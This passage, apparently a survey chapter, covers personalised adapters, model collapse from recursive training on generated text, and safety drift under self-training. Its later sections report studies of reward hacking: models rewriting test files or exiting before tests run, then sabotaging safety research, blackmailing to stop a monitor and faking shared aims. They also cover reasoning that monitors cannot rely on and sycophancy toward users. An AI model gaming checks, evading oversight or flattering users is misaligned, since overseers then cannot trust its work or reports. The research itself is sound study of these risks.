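Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* on LaMP, a benchmark in which a model uses records of a person's past behaviour to predict their choices or write as they would. Their system, LINEUP, learns 32 small sets of parameters from many users. For a new user, it combines a few of these sets according to the person's history and current request, then fits only eight numbers to that person. When sorting news articles into categories, a model with no personalisation was right 78.3% of the time. One record of the user's past choices raised this to 80.6%, and the full history raised it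 to 82.2%. A single record therefore gave more than half of the gain, but only because the system had already learned its parameter sets from other users.

### Storing a version for each user

Personalised systems usually store a small adapter for each user rather than a full copy of a large model. An adapter is a set of extra parameters that changes the behaviour of a shared model, and the most common type is LoRA. The adapters that Sui and colleagues tested each had 4.19 million parameters and took up 8.4 megabytes. In *SPRInG* (2026), a smaller adapter took up 6.2 megabytes, and a store of the user's past text added 0.3 megabytes.

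At 8.4 megabytes each, these files take up 8.6 gigabytes for 1,024 users and 8.4 terabytes for a million. LINEUP needs 151 megabytes for its shared parameters plus 16 bytes per user, or about 167 megabytes for a million users. The 16 bytes don't include the user's history, which the system also needs in some form to choose among the shared parameters.

Such a large reduction is possible because users' adapters have a lot in common. Sui and colleagues found that 32 directions learned from some users' adapters, out of thousands of possible ones, accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters. A system with a private adapter for everyone stores that shared part once for every user. A single model trained on everyone's pooled preferences needs even less storage, and it did almost as well in PRISM-X.

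Private adapters can also have side effects. *User as Engram* (Li, 2026) trained adapters to remember personal facts, such as the name of someone's doctor. In a small model without post-training, the average error in predicting unrelated text more than tripled. In stronger models that had learned to follow instructions, the adapters usually helped with questions that required reasoning about the facts, but they made answers worse for up to 20% of users. Li's alternative writes each fact into a table inside the model, where it takes effect only when the relevant words appear. This method uses about 88 kilobytes per user and left predictions of unrelated text essentially unchanged. It works only in models built with such a table from the start, which rules out most existing ones.

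### Preferences in the prompt

The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and put information about the user in the prompt. Most deployed systems do this, Li notes, using either a file of notes about the user or relevant passages found by searching past conversations. This approach requires no training or separate model, and it works with models that developers can use but not modify.

Sui and colleagues compared this method directly with private adapters and with LINEUP to see how much quality it loses. ROUGE measures how many words an output shares with what the person wrote.

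| Task | No personalisation | Past records in the prompt | Private adapter | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie tags (accuracy) | 47.0% | 55.2% | 61.9% | 64.5% |
| News categories (accuracy) | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| Product ratings (average error, lower is better) | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
| Headlines (ROUGE) | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.222 |
| Paper titles (ROUGE) | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.564 |
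| Rewritten tweets (ROUGE) | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.564 | 0.594 |

The private adapter did better than the prompt on five of the six tasks, though the difference on tweets was negligible. The test used Llama-2-7B, from 2023. Newer models are much better at using long prompts, so the adapter's lead might well be smaller today. Training has a clearer advantage over prompting when users have never put their preferences into words, as in Hwang and colleagues' test of flight choices, than when one sentence in the prompt can state them.

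As a middle option, Ma and colleagues used their synthetic conversations to train one model that reads a user's history and rewrites each request before it reaches the main assistant. A judging model scored the results out of 10 for how well they suited the user.

| Method | Suits the user | Completes the task |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 5.41 | 8.48 |
| Full history added to the prompt | 6.94 | 7.89 |
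| Request rewritten by the trained model | 7.20 | 8.26 |

Adding the history alone gave 85% of the improvement in fit. The trained rewriter helped mainly by doing less damage to the task itself. Since all users share one rewriter, the amount of training doesn't grow with the number of users, although each request needs an extra step.

A prompt adds computation to every request, because the model has to read the extra text each time. For a rough comparison with training, suppose a model learns from 50 replies of 300 tokens each. Scoring them twice and updating the model takes about 10 operations per parameter for each token, or 150,000 per parameter in total. Reading a token takes about 2. If the preference fits in a 30-token sentence, the prompt adds 60 operations per parameter to each request, and training uses less computation overall only after 2,500 requests. If the prompt instead contains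 5,000 tokens of history, training uses less after 15. The real break-even point is later in both cases, because a service can save and reuse its processing of repeated text, and because a trained version also has to be stored, tested and replaced whenever the underlying model changes.

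## Repeated training on generated text and model collapse

The cost comparisons so far cover a single round of training. When a model is trained repeatedly on its own text, each round starts from the output of the last, so small errors can build up. The best-known result is model collapse, the gradual loss of rare content and of quality. Researchers disagree about how likely it is outside the laboratory, largely because they have studied different kinds of training loop.

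### Why copying loses information

Suppose 1% of the stories in a collection mention a lighthouse, and a model has learned this share exactly. The model writes 100 stories, and a new model is trained only on those. The chance that none of the 100 mentions a lighthouse is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the new model never writes about lighthouses, and neither does any model trained only on its stories, because the training text doesn't mention them.

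Lighthouses that remain after the first round can still disappear in the next. By chance, they might appear in one, two or three stories, and the next model learns to reproduce that share. Averaged over many runs of the experiment, the share would stay at 1%, but the chance that lighthouses have vanished rises to about 53% after two rounds and more than 80% after ten. Larger samples would make losing lighthouses less likely, but rarer subjects could still disappear. With 10,000 stories per round, a subject that appears in one story in 10,000 has the same 37% chance of going missing.

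*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that if each model copies its training sample perfectly, the process eventually gets stuck on a single kind of output. The chance that a given kind survives equals its original share, so lighthouses, which started in 1% of stories, have a 99% chance of disappearing and a 1% chance of ending up in every story.

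Language models give some probability to text they have never seen, so a rare topic missing from the training data can reappear, but the models can also produce nonsense. Besides chance in sampling, Shumailov and colleagues identify two more sources of error: a model may be too simple for its data, like a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, and the training procedure may favour some solutions over others. They call the loss of rare content early collapse. In late collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

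Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues argue in *A Tale of Tails* (2024) that losing rare content also changes how much a model gains from extra data. Larger collections of human text help partly because they contain more rare content, and generated text contains less of it.

### The experiment in *Nature*

In a study published in *Nature* in July 2024, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed a new training set of the same size. They fine-tuned the next model on it and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

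The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. Fine-tuning on the real articles had cut it from 115 to 34. When the later training sets contained only generated text, perplexity on real articles rose. It rose only slightly when each training set included a random 10% of the original data, though those models also trained for ten passes instead of five. Later generations produced more of the text that the first model was likely to produce, along with some that it would never have produced, so the models were losing unusual content and adding errors of their own.

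The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for a highly likely continuation instead of drawing tokens at random. This probably sped up the loss of rare content, because beam search leaves it out however much text the model writes. The experiment therefore doesn't show how fast rare content would disappear with ordinary sampling.

### Replacing data or accumulating it

In the main version of that experiment, each generation's text replaced the text before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that this is unrealistic, because old text stays available when new text appears. They trained series of small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on simple children's stories, starting each model from scratch. When the newest generated stories replaced the earlier ones, the models' errors on held-out stories grew. When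 the researchers kept all the earlier stories, the errors stayed the same or shrank for every model size and sampling temperature they tried.

The accumulated collections were also larger, which could have explained the difference. The researchers therefore trained some models on generated stories alone, using as many as the accumulated collections contained. These models still got worse, though more slowly.

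The arithmetic is easiest to follow if each model does nothing but estimate an average. Every new batch of data is centred on the last model's estimate, plus some random error. If the batch replaces all earlier data, the next model takes on the whole of that error, and the expected squared error grows by the same amount each round. If the model keeps everything, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the data and moves the estimate by only a tenth of its own error. In squared terms, it adds a hundredth. The total is then

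1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Training data for each new model | 10th model | 100th model |
|---|---|---|
| The newest generated batch only | 10 | 100 |
| Generated data only, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All earlier data, real and generated | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| The same amount of real data | 0.10 | 0.01 |

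Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that the error stays bounded in linear regression. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the idea and points out that whoever trains the models doesn't need to know which data are real, as long as they keep all the data.

Accumulation worked less well for images. In an experiment with pictures of faces, errors still rose slowly when Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the data. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but lost smaller details such as glasses.

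### How a small synthetic share can hurt

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict this. They report that a training set with as little as 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as the set grows. Their theory also uses linear regression. The model trains once on a mixture in which the synthetic part follows a slightly different relationship from the real part. With enough data, the ordinary errors from small samples disappear, but an error remains of about

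(synthetic share)² × mismatch,

where the mismatch measures how far the synthetic relationship is from the real one. The share is squared because the model settles part of the way between the two relationships, and the formula measures squared error. If 10% of the data are synthetic, the model ends up 10% of the way towards the wrong relationship, and its squared error is 1% of what it would be with synthetic data alone.

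By the same formula, a synthetic share of 1% leaves one ten-thousandth of that error. The "1%" result therefore means that improvement has a limit, but the remaining error may be far too small to notice. It matters more when the synthetic data are poor or the share is large. The theory also predicts that poor synthetic data harms larger models more, until they have more parameters than training examples, after which size may help. Dohmatob and colleagues found support for their theory in experiments with small GPT-2 models trained on stories.

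The last two rows of the table above show how both groups can be right. With accumulated data, the hundredth model's error is only 1.63 times the first model's. But the hundredth model has a hundred times as much data, and that much real data would have cut the error to a hundredth of the first model's. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that keeps growing with each round, which accumulation avoids. Dohmatob and colleagues also count it as collapse when extra data fails to help.

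The accumulation experiments and Dohmatob and colleagues also make different assumptions about where the mismatch comes from. In the accumulation experiments, the generating models learned from the real data, so a large and varied first collection keeps all the later errors small. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a mismatch that stays the same however much real data there is, which is closer to the case of a developer whose training text includes the output of someone else's flawed model.

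*Position* (2025), a paper on the competing definitions of model collapse, adds that collapse depends largely on how the share of real data changes over time. This share drops to zero after one round if new data replace old, and falls gradually towards zero if data accumulate. Adding fresh human text can prevent collapse, but how much is needed remains an open question. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), current evidence suggests that small fixed proportions are not enough.

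### What filtering changes

All of these results assume that nobody checks the generated data. In practice, developers usually discard some of it, and choosing what to keep brings in outside information. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the checker is imperfect. In its theory, the model again fits a linear relationship, and the checker accepts only data points close enough to its own, possibly wrong, estimate of that relationship.

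Each round of training adds random error, and without a checker nothing corrects it. A checker moves the model towards the checker's own estimate in each round. Over many rounds, if the number of accepted samples keeps growing, the model ends up at that estimate, whether or not it is right.

Suppose the correct value is 10, the model starts at 12, and the checker's estimate is 9. If each round halves the distance to the checker's estimate and random error is negligible, the model moves as follows.

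| Round | Model's value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 2 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 9.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 9.38 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 9.19 | 0.81 |
| Many | 9 | 1 |

The error shrinks at first because the model passes close to the truth as it moves toward the checker's estimate, and then it grows again. A developer who stopped after two rounds would conclude that the method worked. In this example even the final model is better than the original, but a checker further from the truth than the starting model would leave it worse. Using a stricter checker changes how quickly the model reaches the checker's estimate, but the model still ends up there.

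Yi and colleagues tested the theory on a model that draws handwritten digits, starting with only 500 real images. After 40 rounds of training on images filtered by a checker, the model scored 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a model trained on all 60,000 real images. However, the checker had learned from those 60,000 images, so the filtering gave the model information from data it never saw. With weaker checkers, the gains stopped early or reversed, and with no checker, quality got much worse.

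They also trained a small language model to summarise news articles and, in each round, kept the one-eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. The model's scores rose and then levelled off. Without the filter, they fluctuated around the starting point for 15 rounds, so the model neither improved nor collapsed in that time.

A stricter check isn't always better, even when the checker is never wrong. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, analyse a checker that compares each answer with the true relationship and accepts those within a set distance of it. Tightening this limit improves the accepted answers but leaves fewer of them. If training adjusts only some of the model's parameters, the error can fall and then rise as the limit tightens. If the generated answers barely vary, the checker mostly accepts cases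 that the model already gets right, and the model learns little. With enough variety and a tight enough limit, each round of training that updates the whole model shrinks the effect of its initial error by a constant factor.

### Code models that review their own work

In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) tested repeated training on generated programs. They point out that AI tools now write code that enters public repositories, where later models may learn from it, and that these tools increasingly review such code too. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those for 3,000 steps.

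The researchers compared training without review to training with two kinds of filter. External checks accepted programs that compiled, or that were long enough and not too repetitive. For self-review, the model generated 20,000 programs and kept the quarter that were most predictable to it, or that it rated most clearly as "good" rather than "bad". The table shows how often a single attempt at a HumanEval+ problem was correct and, for each kind of filter, gives the version with the best final score.

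| Model | Before training | No review | External check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 (3 billion) | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion) | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama (7 billion) | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model ended far below its starting point. Self-review had the best final score for three of the four models, despite the paper's warning against it. But no filter was reliably better than the others. On MBPP+, another set of programming problems, self-review came first only for SantaCoder, and two models did best with no review.

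Self-review is risky because training changes a model's ratings as well as its outputs. In the clearest case, the model's ratings of its own programs rose from round to round while fewer of its solutions were correct. Song and colleagues call this a rubber stamp, and prove that if a model rates everything it writes equally highly, filtering by its ratings has the same effect as no filter. By the fifth round, only 32.0% of the programs that Qwen2.5-Coder approved would run, compared with 33.4% of those it trained on without review.

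The external check changed the training data, since 89.8% of the programs that passed the compilation test would run. It didn't stop the decline because none of the external checks tested whether a program solved its task, and a program can compile and run but still give the wrong answer. The researchers conclude that stable training needs external checks, but their results show only that these checks were too weak. Checking programs against unit tests might have had a very different result.

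The study also tested adding a little fresh, verified data. The model kept 36% of its original score without a filter, 25% with filtering, and 18% when fresh data made up 5% of each filtered training set. Results in this study varied too erratically to conclude that the fresh data did harm. For example, randomly reversing 5% of a filter's decisions did more damage on HumanEval than reversing 20%. But the experiment does not support the idea that a small amount of good data is enough to stop a decline.

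### Why RLVR can succeed where these loops fail

RLVR also trains a model on its own text, but it usually makes the model better at its task, even though a run may have thousands of rounds of sampling and updating. These code models were ruined after five rounds.

Part of the explanation is that RLVR checks outputs against stored answers and tests, which bring in outside information about correctness. GRPO also penalises failures as well as reinforcing successes, and its rewards have no effect once every answer in a group is correct, whereas training a model to copy filtered outputs keeps raising the probability of whatever passed the filter. RLVR also samples new rollouts every few updates, so a mistake that has become more common soon appears in them, and the checker can penalise it. Song and colleagues' models, by contrast, trained on a fixed set of programs for 3,000 steps before writing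 any new ones.

How outputs are checked seems to matter most. STaR trained only on successes, sampled in large batches from a fixed version of the model, and the model still improved because its outputs were checked against stored answers. Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote training used fresh samples and penalised answers that lost the vote, but eventually collapsed because the vote measured only agreement. Self-play on programs also collapsed when Pu and colleagues stopped filtering out invalid tasks. Fresh sampling and penalties for failure therefore can't make up for a check that doesn't measure correctness, though they may help a good check work for longer. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, which used neither within a round, the second round of training on programming problems lowered test scores.

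Success also means different things in the two fields. Yi and colleagues point out that RLVR aims to increase a reward, while researchers studying model collapse test whether a model still reflects the real data. A model trained on maths problems can become more accurate while losing unusual correct methods, as happens in many RLVR runs. Its reward increases, but by the standard of the lighthouse example, it has lost information.

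### A single round without a filter

Thinking Machines had Qwen3-32B answer a broad set of chat requests at a temperature of 1, then fine-tuned the same model on its own answers. On average this should change nothing, but the model's score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows checkable instructions, fell at every learning rate large enough to be useful.

The suggested cause is chance variation in each finite batch, which changes the model slightly. From then on, the stored answers come from an older version of the model, and the gap between the old and current versions grows. Gradually reducing the learning rate stopped the decline but didn't restore the lost ability. On-policy distillation avoids this problem because the student keeps generating new text and a fixed teacher corrects it if it drifts.

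Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, found that training a model on its own unfiltered text can sometimes help. They used pretrained models that had no post-training. Each model generated text without a prompt, starting from the marker that opens a document, and then trained on about five million tokens of it for 40 passes. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved on tests of reasoning, maths and programming. Some gains lasted, but on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the largest gain came early and then almost disappeared. Training on the same amount of ordinary web-style text did not produce the gains in reasoning and programming, so extra training alone does not explain them.

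The same procedure gave Llama-3.2-1B small gains on multiple-choice tests, none in maths, and worse results in programming. Results also depended on which model generated the text. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved most when trained on its own text, and next most on text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model of the same generation. It improved less on text from the newer and stronger Qwen3-8B, and text from Llama often made it worse. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that such training brings out abilities the model already has, and only when the text suits the model. They are cautious about the reason, because neither the text's resemblance to the test questions nor its average probability under the model predicted which text would help.

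These results don't necessarily conflict with the decline Thinking Machines saw. Qwen3-32B had already learned to follow instructions in post-training, and random changes could easily damage a skill like that. An untuned model has less of that skill to lose and may have abilities it seldom uses. Alemohammad and colleagues also used a very low learning rate. Both experiments had only one round of generation, so neither shows what would happen if the improved model generated the next training set.

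Forgetting rare text can be useful. In a further experiment with Pythia, a family of open models, training on self-generated text cut the models' ability to reproduce passages of their training data word for word by more than 95%, without lowering their test scores. This loss of rare sequences, which would count as damage in a study of collapse, may protect the privacy of people whose text was in the training data.

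### From laboratory loops to real training data

Laboratory experiments on model collapse usually involve small models, one source of generated text and few outside influences. Real collections of training text differ in ways that should slow a collapse. They accumulate text over time and have grown quickly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that the first Llama model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The generated text in these collections comes from many different models. People choose and edit at least some of it before publishing it, and developers filter it again before training.

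The type of generated text also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) studied a single round of pretraining on mixtures of natural and synthetic text. Rephrased versions of existing documents often helped. Textbook-style passages that a model wrote from scratch often made results worse, even when most of the mixture was natural text. Training on these passages also produced some of the patterns that researchers associate with collapse. Rephrasing keeps much of a human document's content, which may explain the difference. Synthetic data therefore don't always cause harm, but one round of training can't show whether small losses would add up over several generations of models.

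The advice to keep human text separate is also hard to follow, because web collections rarely record who or what wrote each document. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score that estimates how contaminated a whole collection is with generated text. It measures vocabulary variety, the share of rare phrases, and how closely three small language models' estimates of the text's predictability match. The score could rank collections by contamination, even when the generated text came from a held-out family of models. But in a small fine-tuning test, contamination did not lower accuracy, so the test couldn't show that removing the suspect text would help. Removing more text than was actually synthetic risked doing harm.

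*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) examines whether a system can keep learning when its own past mistakes reappear among its examples. In this mathematical model, a generator sees examples from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new, valid sentences. An opponent can mix the generator's earlier outputs, including invalid ones, into the examples. If a fixed number of examples is enough to learn any of the possible languages, the generator can still succeed and needs no more examples than it would without them. Under weaker guarantees, some sets of languages can be learned from clean examples but not from contaminated ones. Some of the successful strategies resemble data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering, but the negative results show that these can't work in every case. Because the opponent is hostile, the theory describes what is possible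 in the worst case and doesn't predict what will happen on the web.

Early collapse affects rare content, which most benchmarks can miss because they measure average performance on common tasks. A model could lose knowledge of a minority dialect or an uncommon disease while its average score stayed the same or rose. Shumailov and colleagues warn that rare events often matter most to marginalised groups. To notice such a loss, a developer would have to test for rare content directly, using human text collected before generated text became common.

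## Changes in safety behaviour caused by self-training

Maths and programming scores don't measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Developers usually teach refusal in post-training, and a later round of training on maths or code may include no harmful requests. That round can make the model better at its task but less likely to refuse. The model may also pick up a trait from text that shows no sign of it, or learn to cheat on certain tests and then cheat elsewhere.

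### Why task training can weaken refusals

In RLVR, the reward depends only on whether an output passes the check. A model uses many of the same parameters to solve maths problems and to respond to harmful requests, so an update that improves its maths can also change how it responds to those requests, and the reward does not correct this change. The model may well become more compliant, because maths training sometimes rewards attempts but never refusals.

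A KL penalty gives little protection against changes in safety behaviour, because it measures drift only on the text the model writes during training. If the prompts are all maths problems, the penalty does not measure changes in how the model answers a request for malware. Developers can put such requests back into training, as DeepSeek did when it used a safety reward in the last round of R1's training. This is harder in self-play, where the model writes the problems.

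### Refusals before and after

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested five published models before and after self-training. All five became less safe on tests such as HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. Four came from the Absolute Zero self-play experiments and had started as Qwen2.5 base or coding models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. The fifth was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, trained on planning tasks in environments that a language model had invented. The researchers also ran Absolute Zero themselves for 200 steps, testing the model every ten steps, and found that its safety gradually declined throughout the run.

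A sixth model, which operates a computer, trained on tasks chosen to target its recent failures. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before this training, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

The Absolute Zero results are a poor test of whether self-training weakens trained refusals, because base models have not had the post-training that teaches a chat model to refuse. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) instead trained three small chat models for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and with EVOL-RL, a form of GRPO that needs no answer key. They then measured how many of 520 harmful requests each model refused. The table gives the results for EVOL-RL.

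| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 96.2% | 72.1% |

Absolute Zero produced a similar decline. Most of it came in the first 200 steps, but it continued with further training, and the Gemma model's refusal rate fell to 61.2% after 5,000 steps.

### Is the self-written text to blame?

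Both studies compare each model only with its own earlier version, so the decline could be an effect of fine-tuning in general. To attribute it to self-generated text, researchers would also need to test a copy of the model trained for just as long on similar problems written by people.

Liu and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues, showing that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Shao and colleagues also saw safety fall after training on self-generated data that contained nothing explicitly harmful.

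Refusals can fall even without training. In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B wrote notes on strategies that had worked in past software repairs. With those notes in its prompt and its parameters unchanged, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%.

A third experiment used software that searches for the best sequence of steps for a programming task. The winning sequence generated three answers and chose one, and refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Choosing among three attempts could explain most of this drop. If the attempts were independent and the sequence always chose an answer over a refusal, it would refuse only when all three attempts were refusals, which is 0.363³, or 4.8% of the time. The real attempts were probably not independent, but the example shows how selecting for completed tasks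 can remove refusals without anyone intending it.

These results suggest that pressure to complete tasks is a more likely cause of the changes in safety behaviour than self-written text. Self-training may still be riskier in practice, because it can run for thousands of steps with nobody reading the data.

### Restoring or protecting refusals

One remedy is to repeat some safety training afterwards. When Shao and colleagues did this with a seven-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model, the share of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.8%, still below its level before self-training.

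Liu and colleagues tried to prevent the loss instead. They used a transcoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They found that less than 2% of these features made refusal more likely across three collections of harmful prompts. Switching those features off in the Llama model cut refusals from 96.2% to 48.7%. Changing the same number of random features moved the rate by no more than about eight percentage points in either direction.

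During training, the researchers then penalised changes in those features:

objective = task objective − λ × change in the refusal features.

This works like a KL penalty, but it applies to a small part of the model's internal activity and uses a separate set of reference prompts. All three models kept refusing more than 95% of harmful requests, and the Gemma model still refused 95.8% after 5,000 steps. Task scores rose about as much as they did without the penalty. A more conventional method, adding a reward model for safety, gave weaker protection and smaller gains on the tasks.

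If λ is too high, the remedy also makes the model refuse harmless requests. The researchers chose a setting that kept such refusals below 18%, which could still mean refusing about one harmless request in six. The paper also gives the value of λ as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. Its result for a larger Gemma model without the remedy, 69.85%, is identical to the Qwen result, which may be a copying error. The method looks promising, but these details make the exact figures hard to rely on.

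### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Removing every harmful or odd example from the training data may not be enough to keep training safe, as Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 with an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy often named the one the first had been told it loved.

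The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student come from the same original model. Copies of one model have the same internal connections between apparently unrelated outputs, so training a student to reproduce a teacher's slightly unusual numbers can also move it towards the teacher's other preferences. A model from a different family has different connections, so training it on the same numbers doesn't transfer the trait.

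Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. When they trained the student with a LoRA adapter, the adapter's size affected how strongly a preference passed to it. A preference for cats passed most strongly with a small adapter and a preference for eagles with a larger one, while a preference for dolphins didn't pass at all. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters.

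The system prompt also affected the results. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After fine-tuning on numbers generated by a copy with a bias towards wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4%, but only if the test used the same system prompt as the training. With no system prompt in the test, the figure was at most 13.1%.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. That fits the open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues found stronger and more consistent effects when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method, so it is unclear whether those effects depended on LoRA. Even an effect limited to LoRA could still matter for personalised models, which often rely on LoRA adapters.

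When a model trains on text from its own family, it meets the condition that teacher and student share an origin almost by definition. In self-distillation, as in the animal experiments, the teacher differs from the student only in its prompt. The condition also holds when developers merge specialised versions of one model into a single student. If one version has picked up a bad trait, filtering out its incorrect maths answers would not remove the trait. However, the experiments mostly concerned favourite animals and a single round of training, so they don't show whether serious faults would build up over many rounds.

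### Cheating that spreads

Learning one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as exploiting a checker, can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reported it. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models in that work learned to cheat on programming tasks and then sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims.

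Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave 103 programming problems incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt hinted at two ways to cheat, one of which was ending the program before the tests could run. After 24 steps of GRPO, the models that learned to cheat did so nearly every time. In other evaluations, these models were more likely to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, or to invent a legal violation by a colleague.

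The same training on a version of the problems without the loopholes did not make the model misbehave more. This suggests that the cheating caused the increase, not reinforcement learning on code in general. But 24 steps is a short run, so the comparison doesn't rule out a slower loss of refusals like the one Liu and colleagues measured over 500 steps.

The most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but the idea is that cheating with permission is not a sign of bad character, so training is less likely to strengthen other bad behaviour. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, models trained with such a prompt misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned to cheat. Another replication, by researchers at the UK AI Security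 Institute, found no measurable benefit.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this belief in advance, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model came to describe cheating favourably, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its average misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. So a model's stated opinions may be a poor guide to how later training will change it.

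Models can also pick up habits from generated examples. In *Countdown-Code*, models that learned to cheat from another model's solutions also copied its method. After fine-tuning on those solutions, Qwen2.5-7B nearly always cheated by rewriting the test file, while a smaller Qwen model that discovered cheating by itself changed the target number in the problem. The cheating then appeared on HumanEval, a set of programming problems outside the training data.

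The share of bad examples mattered too. After fine-tuning on 2,000 examples, Qwen2.5-3B cheated about 19% of the time when 5% of the examples showed cheating, and about half the time when 10% or 20% did. The same risk arises when a model trains on its own filtered solutions, because a successful cheat passes the filter.

### When the written reasoning doesn't produce the answer

Reading a model's reasoning can reveal cheating only if the reasoning affects what the model does. Rewarding the final answer doesn't guarantee this, because a model can earn the same reward by choosing an answer first and then writing a plausible explanation.

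Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much the reasoning matters by cutting it short. They stopped the model after k tokens of reasoning, made it answer, and compared the probability of its usual answer with the probability after all T tokens:

importance = average over k of D(p_k, p_T),

where D is a measure of the difference between the two probabilities, related to the KL divergence. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 before it has written anything and keeps it there throughout, the score is zero and the reasoning made no difference. If the probability stays at 0.1 until the last few steps and then jumps to 0.9, the score is about 0.5 bits.

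Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, one at a time. The importance of the reasoning fell on 19 of them, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. A second measure tested whether GPT-4o-mini could get the same answer from the reasoning, with and without seeing the question. This measure fell on 17 puzzles, often because the reasoning had turned into a vague plan with no worked steps.

Both measures may have ended low on some puzzles because those puzzles did not need reasoning. The model did about five percentage points better on them when the researchers trained it to answer directly than when it reasoned. On the other puzzles, reasoning gave an advantage of 18 points. Both measures also rose reliably on puzzles where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 points. A model's reasoning may therefore be more informative to a monitor on hard tasks than on easy ones, although these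 were small models that had not previously been trained to reason at length.

Two methods improved the scores. On eight puzzles where both scores had been near zero, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 64 examples of clear reasoning from a stronger model. After reinforcement learning, the importance score reached about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the examples. Adding either score to the reward also improved both scores, with little effect on accuracy. This second method suits a model that trains only on its own text because it needs no outside examples.

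### Users who steer the model

Learning from users' replies can push a model towards telling users what they want to hear, a pressure that is absent when a maths checker grades its answers. Suppose a user shares a business plan, the model says it has a serious flaw, and the user replies, "You're being too negative." Self-distillation on that complaint would make the model less likely to criticise the next plan, whether or not its criticism was correct.

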